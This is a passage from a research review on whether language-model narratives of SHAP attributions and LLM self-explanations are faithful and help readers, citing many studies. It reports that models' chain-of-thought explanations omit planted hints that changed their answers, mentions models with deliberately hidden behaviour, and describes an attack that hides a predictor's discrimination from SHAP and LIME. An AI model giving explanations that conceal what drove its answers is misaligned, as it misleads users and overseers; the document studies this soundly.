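A better comparison would apply the earlier studies' extraction test to the texts written without attributions and score them against the SHAP tables the narrators had not received. If 85% of the signs were correct in those texts and 98% were correct in texts written with the table, the table would have improved sign accuracy by only 13 percentage points.

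General knowledge may be a poor guide on some data. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) had language models classify financial cases and compared their SHAP values with those of LightGBM, a tree-based predictor. The two sets of values agreed on the direction of a feature's effect only 50% to 60% of the time on average, barely better than chance. The language models were not asked to guess how LightGBM worked, so the comparison is indirect.

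### Learning about a predictor from its outputs

In the energy study, a narrator without attributions received one forecast and the feature values behind it. A single output reveals almost nothing about which features the predictor relied on. A language model can identify them much better from many outputs, as *Are Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?* (Kroeger, Ley and colleagues, 2023) showed with GPT-4.

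Researchers made small random changes to a case, ran the predictor on each altered version and gave GPT-4 the results of 16 of these runs. They then asked GPT-4 to rank the features by importance. They had replaced the feature names with letters, so GPT-4 could not rely on general knowledge about them.

In one example with four features, the output tended to change when A fell or C rose, while B and D showed no clear pattern. GPT-4 looked for the pattern by reading through the rows, and it correctly ranked the features A, C, B, D. LIME uses the same kind of evidence but fits a linear model to it.

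The researchers measured faithfulness in two main ways. For a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, the weights are known, so the researchers counted how many of GPT-4's top features were among those with the largest weights. For a neural network, they made small changes to the features GPT-4 had named and measured how much the output moved, with larger movements scoring better. They also used two related scores to check the order of the features and the effect of changing the features GPT-4 had not named.

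The table gives the results for a credit dataset with ten features. GPT-4 had detailed instructions on how to compare the features. Gradient methods use the predictor's internal workings to calculate how sensitive its output is to each feature.

| Method | Share of top features matched (logistic regression) | Movement in output (neural network) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.00 | 0.173 |
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.165 |
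| SHAP | 0.21 | 0.098 |
| Random ranking | 0.17 | 0.053 |

The claim that GPT-4 matched gradient methods therefore holds for the neural network but not for the logistic regression, where the right answer was known. The pattern is the same on the other three datasets, where GPT-4 matched 67% to 88% of the top features and gradient methods matched essentially all of them.

SHAP's low scores do not mean that GPT-4 explained these predictions more faithfully than SHAP did. In a linear predictor with independent features, a feature with a large weight but an average value correctly gets a SHAP value of zero, yet the score counts this as a miss because it is based only on the weights. The neural network test measures the effect of small changes. Gradient methods calculate this effect and GPT-4 had received examples of it, but SHAP measures something else.

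On a dataset about reoffending, with a simpler prompt, GPT-4 correctly named the logistic regression's top feature in only about 1% of cases. It listed features of nearly equal importance in alphabetical order. The detailed instructions raised the figure to 27%. Giving GPT-4 more examples tended to lower its agreement with the true weights, whereas LIME improved with more data. GPT-4 took about 26 minutes to explain 100 cases, compared with 10 seconds for SHAP.

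### What later work found

Later work has cast doubt on the scores. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, point out that comparing explanations against fixed weights rewards a method for giving the same explanation in every case. They also used Slack and colleagues' attack, which hides a predictor's discrimination from SHAP and LIME, to test the two scores based on small changes.

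Ten tests checked whether two scores ranked the true explanation above a false one. The score computed by changing the features named in the explanation failed three times, and the score computed by changing the other features failed seven times. In one test on German Credit data, the predictor's output for realistic applications depended only on sex. On the first score, the explanation that named sex got 0.032, while one that named an irrelevant feature got 0.148.

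Rawal and colleagues' own score uses only real cases. It finds the cases most similar on the features an explanation names and checks whether their outputs predict the output being explained. The score favored the true explanation in all ten tests, but the researchers had designed it with this kind of attack in mind.

Some evidence also suggests that calculating importance works better than asking a language model to judge it. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) compared a version of SHAP with a language model that assigned importance scores directly. On code generation, the SHAP method gave less importance to irrelevant parts of the input.

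Current language models can write and run code, so they could still investigate a predictor by running it repeatedly and calculating the effects instead of estimating them from 16 rows. But a narrator that receives only one case and its output can't do this.

### Swapping the predictor

A direct test of whether a narrative depends on the predictor would change the predictor and keep everything else the same. Suppose a lender trains two equally accurate predictors on the same loan data. One never receives the applicant's checking account status and the other never receives the length of the loan. The lender then picks an applicant to whom both assign the same risk:

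| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature withheld | Checking account | Loan length |
| Predicted risk | 70% | 70% |
| Largest SHAP value | Loan length | Checking account |

The narrator writes letters about both predictions, and each prompt includes the applicant's full profile. A faithful letter can't give the checking account as a reason for predictor A's prediction, or the length of the loan for predictor B's, because those features were withheld from the respective predictors. Withholding a feature lets us know part of the right answer without relying on SHAP.

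Without attributions or a list of the features each predictor used, the prompts are identical, so any difference between the letters is due to chance. A grader might rate a letter highly if it gives both the long loan and the low balance as reasons, but that letter would be wrong about both predictors.

The test would need several letters per prompt, because the same prompt can produce different texts. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) similarly warns against treating a single run as conclusive when language models explain their own decisions. The letters about A and B would have to differ more than repeated letters about A do, and in the right way, so a change in tone or paragraph order would not count.

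Including two predictors that work the same way would also help. Rawal and colleagues argue that explanations should change when an equally good model uses a different mechanism, and stay the same when the mechanism is the same. If a narrator writes different reasons for predictor A and an exact copy of it, something other than the predictor caused the difference.

A failure can occur even when the narrator uses the SHAP values, because two different predictors can have the same SHAP table for a case, as the additive and matching models did. The lender should check that the two tables differ before concluding that the narrator did not use them.

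### How close existing studies come

Several experiments cover part of this test. *DISSOLVR* compared narratives about a trained predictor with narratives about one with random settings. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a similar check in 2018, in which an explanation should change when random numbers replace the predictor's weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls passing that check necessary but not sufficient. A random predictor is also an easy comparison, because it differs from the trained one in accuracy and outputs as well as in how it uses the features.

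Lukassen and colleagues used several predictors, but these differed in accuracy and made different forecasts, ranging from 164 to 262 kWh for one week in November 2009. Grades from language models also would not have shown whether the reasons changed appropriately. The inverted-table experiment came closer to showing this, since most signs in the narratives followed the altered SHAP values, but the predictor itself had not changed.

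*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compares different predictors that give the same answer, but only on their SHAP values. It uses four tree-based predictors and a logistic regression, trained on each of 24 datasets, and keeps only the cases on which all five agree. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons between two predictors, their feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5. At least one of the top three features differed in 76.8% of comparisons, and all three differed in 8%.

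Tree-based predictors agreed with each other more (average correlation 0.68) than with the logistic regression (0.42). Part of that gap may come from the explanation method, because the study used TreeSHAP for the trees and the sampling-based KernelSHAP for the logistic regression. The trees were also more accurate, at about 82% compared with 79% for the logistic regression. Still, the results suggest suitable pairs for a swap test would be easy to find.

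Researchers call a group of models with similar performance a Rashomon set. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for models that reach the same decision from different features. Some pairs of models, however, differ too little for a useful comparison. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) trained five kinds of black-box model on simulated credit scores with a known formula. The models' SHAP values differed somewhat, but in all five, recent credit inquiries had the largest average effect and length of credit history the second largest. The same short narrative about the typical case could therefore be correct for all five.

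Li also generates written explanations, but defines faithfulness as how well they reflect the true patterns in the data. By that definition, one explanation could be faithful for every predictor trained on the same data. A swap test needs the stricter definition, because two predictors can use different features to capture the same pattern.

Census income data would make a good first test. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* examined 200 people for whom XGBoost and a logistic regression made the same prediction. XGBoost's top features were consistently marital status, family relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were education, sex and age. A narrator that relied on general knowledge rather than the SHAP values might well give education and occupation as the main reasons for both models' predictions.

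## Do readers understand the predictor better?

A faithful narrative is useful only if people learn something from it. Some researchers ask people what they think of a narrative. Others give people a task, such as working out how a change in the input will affect the predictor's output, and check whether the narrative improves their answers. Opinion surveys give much more favourable results than tasks do.

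### Convincing stories and correct answers

In the best-known favourable result, Martens and colleagues report that over 90% of a general audience found their XAIstories convincing. They surveyed 70 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the 66 who finished and passed an attention check. Each person read two of GPT-4's stories, with an overview of the features but no SHAP values. The researchers asked, "Do you think this story provides a convincing interpretation of the model's prediction?", and 93.2% of the answers were yes.

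This measures plausibility, because people who could not see the SHAP values had no way to notice a reversed sign. The researchers also surveyed 36 data scientists from their own network, who saw the SHAP values and a plot alongside the stories, and 77.8% of their answers were yes. Only 38.9% of them felt more confident in their own understanding with the stories, although 91.7% expected the stories to have that effect on a general audience.

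Another survey in the same paper suggests that a story can convince people without containing much information about the model. GPT-4 explained why an image classifier had mislabelled pictures, such as a lighthouse it labelled a missile. Some prompts told GPT-4 about a part of the picture that changed the label when blurred. 75.4% of respondents found the story at least as convincing as one they had written themselves when the prompt included this information, and 66.8% still did when it was left out.

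Only the fourth survey tested understanding. Its 68 participants played a bank employee and answered four questions about loan decisions, once with a story and once with a SHAP plot.

| Question | Correct with story | Correct with plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best describes why this person got a poor (or good) assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| If features X and Y increase (or decrease), how is this likely to affect the model's decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
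| Which statement corresponds to the story (or plot)? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Which credit decision would you make? (share agreeing with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The differences on the first two questions are statistically significant. The second question comes closest to testing *simulatability*, which is how well someone given an explanation can predict the predictor's output. With a story, 44 of the 68 people answered it correctly, compared with 33 with a plot. This is direct evidence that a story can help lay readers understand a predictor better than a plot of the same SHAP values.

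But every question was about a different applicant, so a story and a plot never covered the same case, and the plots may have covered harder ones. The first question also favors the stories, because it asks people to choose a summary and GPT-4 had instructions to end each story with one. The 50-point gap therefore probably overstates the difference in understanding.

The survey also shows why self-reports need checking. When asked about speed, 72.1% of respondents preferred the stories, yet they took 10.6% longer on average to answer with a story than with a plot, a difference that was not significant.

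### Ratings of text and charts

Other comparisons also favour text, but mostly in users' ratings. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), the average clarity score was 1.55 for a SHAP plot alone, 2.64 with a generic explanation added and 3.28 with one written for the context. Users with medical expertise could read the plot without this help and preferred shorter explanations.

People may simply like prose. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler attribution method called Occlusion-1, presenting the results as text or charts to members of the public and medical students. Participants reported better comprehension and more trust with Occlusion-1. Once the researchers accounted for format, that advantage remained only when they compared Occlusion-1 as text with SHAP as a chart, so format apparently mattered more than the attribution method.

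In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake reviews, participants also preferred explanations written by language models to highlighted words. In Pourghasem's master's thesis, *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models* (2025), participants preferred them to templates, and most found text and a chart together the most helpful.

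*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports that clinicians were more willing to accept a system's output with a clinical explanation than with SHAP values or no explanation. This greater acceptance is an improvement only if the output is right.

### Five tasks with language models as readers

*Quality Without Usefulness*, by largely the same team as the energy study in the previous section, tests whether well-written narratives help with tasks. The researchers used the same household's data, with XGBoost as the predictor. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a narrative for 60 weekly forecasts, then stood in for human readers, with prompts that described them as having limited knowledge of machine learning. They made 2,730 judgements across five experiments.

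In the comparisons below, the judges always had the forecast, the feature values, the SHAP values and the predictor's usual error, so the experiments test whether prose adds anything to the numbers it is based on. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Task | Accuracy without narrative | Accuracy with narrative | Confidence without | Confidence with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the size of the error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
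| Same task, placebo experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% | 3.81 | 3.95 |
| Predict the response to changed inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Judge new weeks after studying examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| Recognise normal inputs as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| Recognise corrupted inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

None of the gains in accuracy is statistically significant. The only significant effect of narratives on accuracy is the fall in the last row.

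**Judging the size of the error.** The judges had to say whether a forecast was off by less than 5%, by 5–15%, by 15–30% or by more, which was close to impossible. 29 of the 60 forecasts were off by 5–15%, so always choosing that band would have scored 48%, higher than the judges scored under any condition. SHAP values divide a forecast among the model's inputs and contain no information about its accuracy, so a narrative based on them could hardly have helped.

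A narrative can still include an opinion on whether to trust the prediction. For one week in November 2009, the forecast was 175 kWh and the household used 208. GPT-4o wrote "You can reasonably trust the prediction" and suggested a margin of 25 kWh either way, but the forecast was 33 kWh too low.

Most of the judges' extra confidence came from the SHAP values and the usual error rather than the narratives. Average confidence was 3.33 when the judges had only the forecast and feature values, and 3.81 when they also had the SHAP values and the usual error. Adding a narrative raised it to 3.92, but this further increase was not significant.

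The second experiment repeated the task but gave some judges a narrative about a different week, as a placebo explanation. Accuracy with the mismatched narrative was 45.8%. Confidence was 3.90, compared with 3.95 with the correct narrative and 3.81 with none. The researchers conclude that text raises confidence whatever its content.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the averages. The rise in confidence with the mismatched narrative just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the two judges differed. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose from 3.62 to 3.90 with the correct narrative but only to 3.71 with the mismatched one. GPT-4o's stayed at 4.00 with the correct narrative and rose to 4.09 with the mismatched one. The paper also cites experiments by Shymanski and colleagues in which people rated placebic explanations just as satisfying as actionable ones.

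**Predicting the response to changed inputs.** Of the five tasks, this one comes closest to testing whether a reader understands the predictor. The researchers altered the three features with the largest SHAP values, for example by raising or lowering an earlier week's consumption by 25%, and reran the predictor. The judges had to say whether the forecast would rise by more than 5%, fall by more than 5% or stay about the same.

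Narratives multiplied the odds of a correct answer by an estimated 1.37 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 2.37), so they may have helped considerably or done slight harm. They also seem to have helped the judges recognise which of their answers were right. Accuracy rose from 24% at confidence 3 to 71% at confidence 5 with a narrative, and from 41% to 56% without one.

**Transfer to new weeks.** The judges studied five earlier forecasts with their true outcomes, then estimated the error for a new week that had no narrative. Including narratives with the five examples raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 31% to 40%, while GPT-4o's went from 42% to 41%. Always choosing the most common error band would have scored 45%.

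### How faithful text can hide bad data

For the last experiment, the researchers replaced the household's consumption figures for the previous seven weeks with extreme ones, very low in the cold season and very high in the warm season. In a winter week, the latest figure became about 50 kWh, compared with the predictor's baseline of 177. They reran the predictor, recalculated the SHAP values and had new narratives written. The judges had to decide whether each forecast was reliable.

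The SHAP values accurately described how the predictor had responded to the false figures, and the narrators accurately put those values into prose. A narrator might write, for instance, that low consumption in recent weeks pulled the forecast down, which is a sensible reason and a fair account of the predictor's behaviour. A reader also needs to know that 50 kWh is far too low for winter, but the SHAP values do not show this, and the narrators did not use their general knowledge to point it out. The narrators were also given the predictor's usual error, but it was measured on normal data, so it was no guide to these forecasts.

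Such a narrative could score 100% for signs, ranks and values. This experiment suggests that a narrator can hide odd data when it follows the SHAP values closely. The inverted tables showed that it can also hide odd behaviour in a predictor when it follows common sense over the SHAP values.

The fall from 30% to 15% comes mostly from one judge, DeepSeek-R1, which recognised 55% of the corrupted cases without narratives and 29% with them. GPT-4o recognised only 5% without narratives and 1% with them.

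The paper describes this as a reduced ability to detect unreliable forecasts. The judges may instead have become more willing to call any forecast reliable, since they also did so more often for normal inputs. The signal detection measure *d′* shows how well people tell two kinds of case apart, separately from any general leaning toward one answer. Calculated from the averages in the table, it is about 1.1 both with and without narratives. This fits a general shift toward trust better than a loss of discernment, though judges accept corrupted forecasts in either case. The researchers suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the narrative.

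All five experiments concern one household and one predictor. The intervals are also too wide to rule out that narratives moderately improve accuracy on several tasks.

The larger problem is that no people took part, and language models can be poor substitutes for them. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, asked people to judge whether short texts came from a person or a language model, and gave them written hints. People were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, while a language model simulating a participant was right 76.4% of the time.

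### Experiments with people

Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people accept more of an AI's wrong recommendations without improving their joint performance with it. Recent experiments with text written by language models have mostly had similar results.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a pre-registered experiment with 320 people. Each participant saw 20 profiles and judged either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, and the other three also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. GPT-4o explained its own predictions, so the explanations did not involve SHAP values.

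The explanations did not significantly affect people's accuracy. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but the extremely persuasive style did not increase this further. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance came from cases where GPT-4o was wrong. Of the 80 people who saw only the prediction, 24 were more accurate than GPT-4o, compared with 25 in the neutral group and 18 and 19 in the two persuasive groups, though these differences could be due to chance.

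*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the human experiment most like the loan letter. In it, 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a predictor that was right 70% of the time. One group received only the advice. Another also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP. Two groups explored the same explanations through a scripted chat, and for one of these groups the chat also referred to the user's own reasons. The last group could ask questions of GPT-4, which ran the explanation methods and put the results into words.

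| Group | Final accuracy | Switched to the predictor's correct answer | Kept their own correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Scripted chat using their reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 63% | 48% | 11% |

The last two columns cover cases where a person's first answer differed from the predictor's. When the person was right and the predictor wrong, people with only the advice kept their answer more than half the time. People who talked to GPT-4 kept theirs about one time in nine, significantly less often than those with the dashboard. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because the explanations also led people to correct some of their own mistakes.

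We can also use the averages to roughly estimate how well people chose when to overrule the predictor. The advice-only group's final answer differed from the predictor's in 26% of cases, and the group was right in about a third of those. The GPT-4 group differed in only 11% of cases and was right in about a fifth of those. So the people who talked to GPT-4 were worse at choosing when to overrule the predictor. No group reached the 70% that they would have scored by always following it.

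He and colleagues also asked people which three features had influenced their own decisions and compared the answers with the SHAP ranking. The match was significantly worse in the GPT-4 group than in the other groups with explanations. The researchers treat the match as a measure of understanding, but a person could know which features the predictor used and still decide for other reasons. The researchers added the GPT-4 group after pre-registering the study, so its results need confirmation.

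The pattern is similar when people use a language model to answer questions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an explanation made people more accurate when the model's answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. It also made them more confident in both cases and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

Access to the underlying evidence may be a better safeguard. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) studied 208 people who checked facts with an AI system. Those who reported relying on the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who reported relying on it less tended to read the source documents. This is only a correlation, and people who were already sceptical may have chosen to read the sources.

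### Doctors

Doctors can gain a good deal from a language model's advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with the model's help. The study also looked at whether the model's answer came with a citation that supported it:

| When physician and model disagreed | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
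|---|---|---|
| Physician adopted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician resisted incorrect advice | 92% | 35% |

A citation, though different from a narrative, also gives the reader a reason to believe an answer. Here it greatly increased both the benefit of good advice and the danger of bad advice, though the answers with supporting citations may have differed from the others in other ways.

Explanations have not reliably protected doctors from bad advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) tracked where physicians looked as they considered safe and unsafe recommendations from an AI system. The physicians paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, but when the advice was unsafe they did not look noticeably more at any of the four types of explanation. How useful they said the explanations were did not match how long they looked at them.

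*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two further studies. Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations did not remove the harm. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

Surveys of trust cannot reveal this problem. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, a study of heart-rhythm monitoring, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports written by a language model from SHAP values increased their trust in the predictions. Added trust is useful only if it is greater for correct predictions than for wrong ones, which the survey did not test.

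### Training explanations to improve decisions

Shu and colleagues report the clearest recent case of better explanations leading to better decisions. They trained a language model to write hints that would help people correctly identify who or what wrote a text, whereas most models learn to write answers that are correct or that people like. The hints offered advice, such as to look for informal emotional words, without giving a verdict.

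They first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 people who had seen hints from ordinary language models. They used these decisions to train a small program to predict how people would respond to a given text and hint. They then trained the language model Qwen 3.6 by rewarding it for hints that the program predicted would lead to correct decisions.

In a randomised experiment with 693 new participants, people who saw these hints were right an estimated 63.7% of the time. The estimate was 55.1% when the training used decisions simulated by a language model instead of real ones, and 51.0% when it used a language model's preferences between hints. Training on real decisions therefore made a substantial difference, and the hints a language model prefers are not necessarily the ones that help people.

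All four groups in this experiment received hints, so it does not show how much the hints helped. The hints may also have worked by giving away the answer. The researchers note that wording can imply a verdict, as when "neatly balanced" emotional contrasts suggest a machine and "informal emotive language" suggests a person. Participants could have followed such cues without learning to judge a text themselves. A follow-up test on new texts without hints would show whether they had learned anything. The loan letter could be tested the same way, by taking the letters away and asking readers to predict the random forest's decisions on new applicants.

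## What if the black box is a language model explaining itself?

A lender could skip the random forest and ask a language model both to decide on the loan and to explain the decision. Researchers call this a *self-explanation*. The prompt contains no SHAP table, so the model can give any reason that fits the application, and there is nothing for code to check the explanation against.

A self-explanation could still be better than a narrative. A language model describing a random forest receives three or four numbers about it. When a language model explains itself, it uses the same weights that produced its answer, so whatever drove the answer could also inform the explanation. But developers train these models mainly to solve tasks and to write helpful, coherent text, and a convincing reason is enough for that even if it isn't the real one.

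*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that a language model has no access to the process behind its answer. On this view, the model writes the explanation by the same kind of text prediction as the answer, with no record of how it produced that answer. The paper adds that asking for an explanation can change the answer. For instance, a model may write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. That text can influence the answer but may leave out other influences.

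### Hints that the explanation leaves out

In the best-known early demonstration, Turpin and colleagues (2023) asked language models to reason step by step and added something to the prompt to bias the answer. One version of the prompt suggested an answer, and another made (A) the right option in every worked example. Other edits were designed to make the model rely on stereotypes. The biased prompts changed the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention the bias. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes and reuses this test.

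Parcalabescu and Frank illustrate this with a simplified case. A model must say whether 3! equals (A) 3 or (B) 6. Without a hint, it writes that 3! = 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 and picks (B). When the user suggests (A), it writes that 3! = 3 and picks (A). The reasoning looks like an ordinary arithmetic mistake, and a reader who saw only that reasoning would not learn that the user's suggestion had caused it.

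This test is strong because the researchers insert a hint themselves, so they know one cause of the answer. They count an explanation as unfaithful if the hint changed the answer and the explanation does not mention it. Parcalabescu and Frank object that the model may not recognise the hint as an influence, in which case we should not expect the model to report it. The model may therefore not be hiding anything, but its explanation is still just as misleading.

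The test also works only on models that follow the hints. GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, passed on 99% to 100% of questions in three of Parcalabescu and Frank's tasks because inserted text hardly ever changed its answers. Strong models increasingly ignore hints too. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this a vanishing signal, since a model that ignores every hint will pass however poor its explanations are.

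### Stated and measured effects in financial data

Researchers can also measure which features affect a model's answers, without planting a cause, and compare them with the model's own explanation. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* did this with four small open models, which estimated the probability that a Polish company would go bankrupt, that a borrower would repay a loan, and that a finance worker's licence in Hong Kong would expire. The models had not been trained on these datasets.

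The researchers computed SHAP values for 250 cases per dataset by varying the features in the prompt and recording how the model's estimate changed. They then checked whether a feature's SHAP values rose or fell as the feature's value increased. A correlation above 0.1 counted as a positive effect, one below −0.1 as negative, and anything between as neutral. In separate prompts, each naming one feature, they asked the model whether that feature's impact on the classification would be positive, neutral or negative. The table shows how often the stated effect matched the measured one, averaged over the three datasets.

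| Model | Answer only | Answer with a brief reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Random guessing among three options would give 33%. Even for the three most influential features, the models often stated the wrong effect. The researchers suspect that the models inferred the direction from feature names, such as "profit" or "liabilities", regardless of how they had used the numbers. The same tendency led narrators to reverse odd SHAP values.

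These figures are weaker evidence about self-explanation than they look. The prompt was about the task and did not mention the model's own decisions, so a model could be right about what causes bankruptcy and still be marked wrong. The wording was also ambiguous, because a "positive" impact on a classification task could mean that the feature helps to classify. The three datasets had only 47 numerical features in total. The models also predicted poorly, with an average AUC between 0.53 and 0.64. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, and 0.5 is chance. A fairer test would show the model its own prediction for one applicant and ask which features had raised it.

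### Comparing the inputs behind the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank's own method, CC-SHAP, doesn't ask the model about its features at all. It measures which parts of the prompt influenced the answer, then which parts influenced the wording of the explanation, and compares the two. It has four steps:

1. Compute a SHAP value for each token of the input, treating the tokens as features and the probability of the model's answer as the output. This means hiding different sets of tokens and recording how the probability changes.
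2. Divide each SHAP value by the sum of all the absolute values. The results show each token's share of the influence, with its sign.
3. Do the same for every token of the explanation, then average the shares, so that each input token has one share for the explanation as a whole.
4. Calculate how similar the two lists of shares are.

For the last step, the researchers use cosine similarity:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j a_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}$$

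Here *a<sub>j</sub>* is input token *j*'s share of the influence on the answer, and *e<sub>j</sub>* is its share of the influence on the explanation. A score of 1 means the input tokens influenced both in the same proportions, 0 means the two patterns are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite.

As an invented example, take a language model that refuses a loan, and treat each fact in the application as a single token:

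| Input | SHAP value for the answer | Share in the answer | Average share in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48-month loan | +0.30 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Low account balance | +0.15 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Some savings | −0.05 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The numerator is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.32 and the denominator is about 0.50, so the score is 0.64. The length of the loan contributed most to the refusal, but the text was influenced most by the balance.

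The researchers ran CC-SHAP and seven earlier tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 questions per task. On the three tasks in their main results, average CC-SHAP scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.35, and most were close to zero. Models further trained for chat generally scored higher than the base versions, and scores showed no clear trend with model size.

A score near zero is hard to interpret. Writing a sentence differs from choosing a label, so some of the gap may arise even when the stated reasons are right. The researchers had no explanations they knew to be faithful, so they could not find out what score a faithful one would get.

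CC-SHAP also doesn't account for what the explanation means. If the model in the example wrote that the length of the loan had played no part in the refusal, that sentence would depend heavily on the words "48-month loan". The score could go up even though the explanation would be false. The method has this flaw because it avoids the difficult job of interpreting free text. It also inherits SHAP's weaknesses. For example, two quite different processes can have identical SHAP values.

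### Why consistency is not faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that CC-SHAP, like all the earlier tests, checks whether a model's behaviour is consistent with itself rather than whether its explanations are faithful, because none of these tests examines the internal process that led to the answer. A faithful explanation should pass them, but an unfaithful one might pass too if the model produces its answers and explanations through separate internal routes that happen to agree. The researchers mention models with deliberately hidden behaviour as an extreme case.

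The tests disagree widely, which suggests that they don't all measure faithfulness. On one task, the hint test rated 1% of Llama 2 7B's explanations as faithful, while a test that inserts words until the answer changes, then checks whether the explanation mentions them, rated 65% as faithful. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, found similar conflicts between two newer measures. When they used the scores to choose which self-explanations to include as examples in prompts, the choice of measure affected both which examples were selected and how much those examples helped.

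Results also vary with the task. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, checked models' explanations against the models' own answers. For example, they could ask a model to edit a text so that its answer would change, then see whether the answer did change. Faithfulness depended so much on the model and the dataset that they concluded self-explanations cannot generally be trusted. They saw no reason to trust free-form explanations more, since these are harder to check.

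*From Plausible to Actionable* raises a further problem with tests that delete parts of the input. A language model can fill the gaps from general knowledge, and some models still predict the sentiment of a review after researchers remove every word that expresses sentiment. Tiny changes such as a missing comma can also alter an answer. A poor test result may therefore reflect instability in the model rather than a fault in the explanation.

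Some researchers compare explanations with outside evidence instead. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 classify film reviews, news articles and short encyclopedia-style descriptions, and trained simple linear classifiers to find the words that pointed toward or away from each label. When DeepSeek-R1 was right, its explanations mentioned more of the supporting words and fewer of the contradicting ones than when it was wrong. But these words were important to the linear classifiers, not necessarily to DeepSeek-R1. Removing the top supporting words from news articles lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy to 84.8%, compared with 85.4% after removing random words, so it hardly needed them. An explanation that mentions such words is relevant to the text, but this tells us little about what decided the answer.

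The tests are more useful for comparing versions of one model. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) applied the hint test and CC-SHAP to models before and after quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Faithfulness fell by at most 3.9% on average, and larger models lost less. A lender that runs a compressed model on its own computers to protect applicants' data would probably lose little faithfulness. In a separate study, 48 people rated the compressed models' explanations as up to 8.5% less coherent and trustworthy.

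### Do self-explanations help to predict a model's behaviour?

The strongest evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne and colleagues. They apply simulatability to a model's account of itself, so a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will behave in similar cases, regardless of what happens inside the model.

Researchers gave 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of real cases from seven datasets. A model might read about a patient, answer whether the patient has heart disease, and explain why. Five other language models acted as observers. Each saw the case and the answer, and predicted the first model's answer about another patient who differed in one or two features. The observers did this once with the explanation and once without it, for 7,000 pairs of cases.

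The score is the share of the observers' errors that the explanations removed:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

*A* is the observers' accuracy, and NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. For example, if explanations raised accuracy from 80% to 86%, they would remove 6 of the 20 points of error, so the NSG would be 30%.

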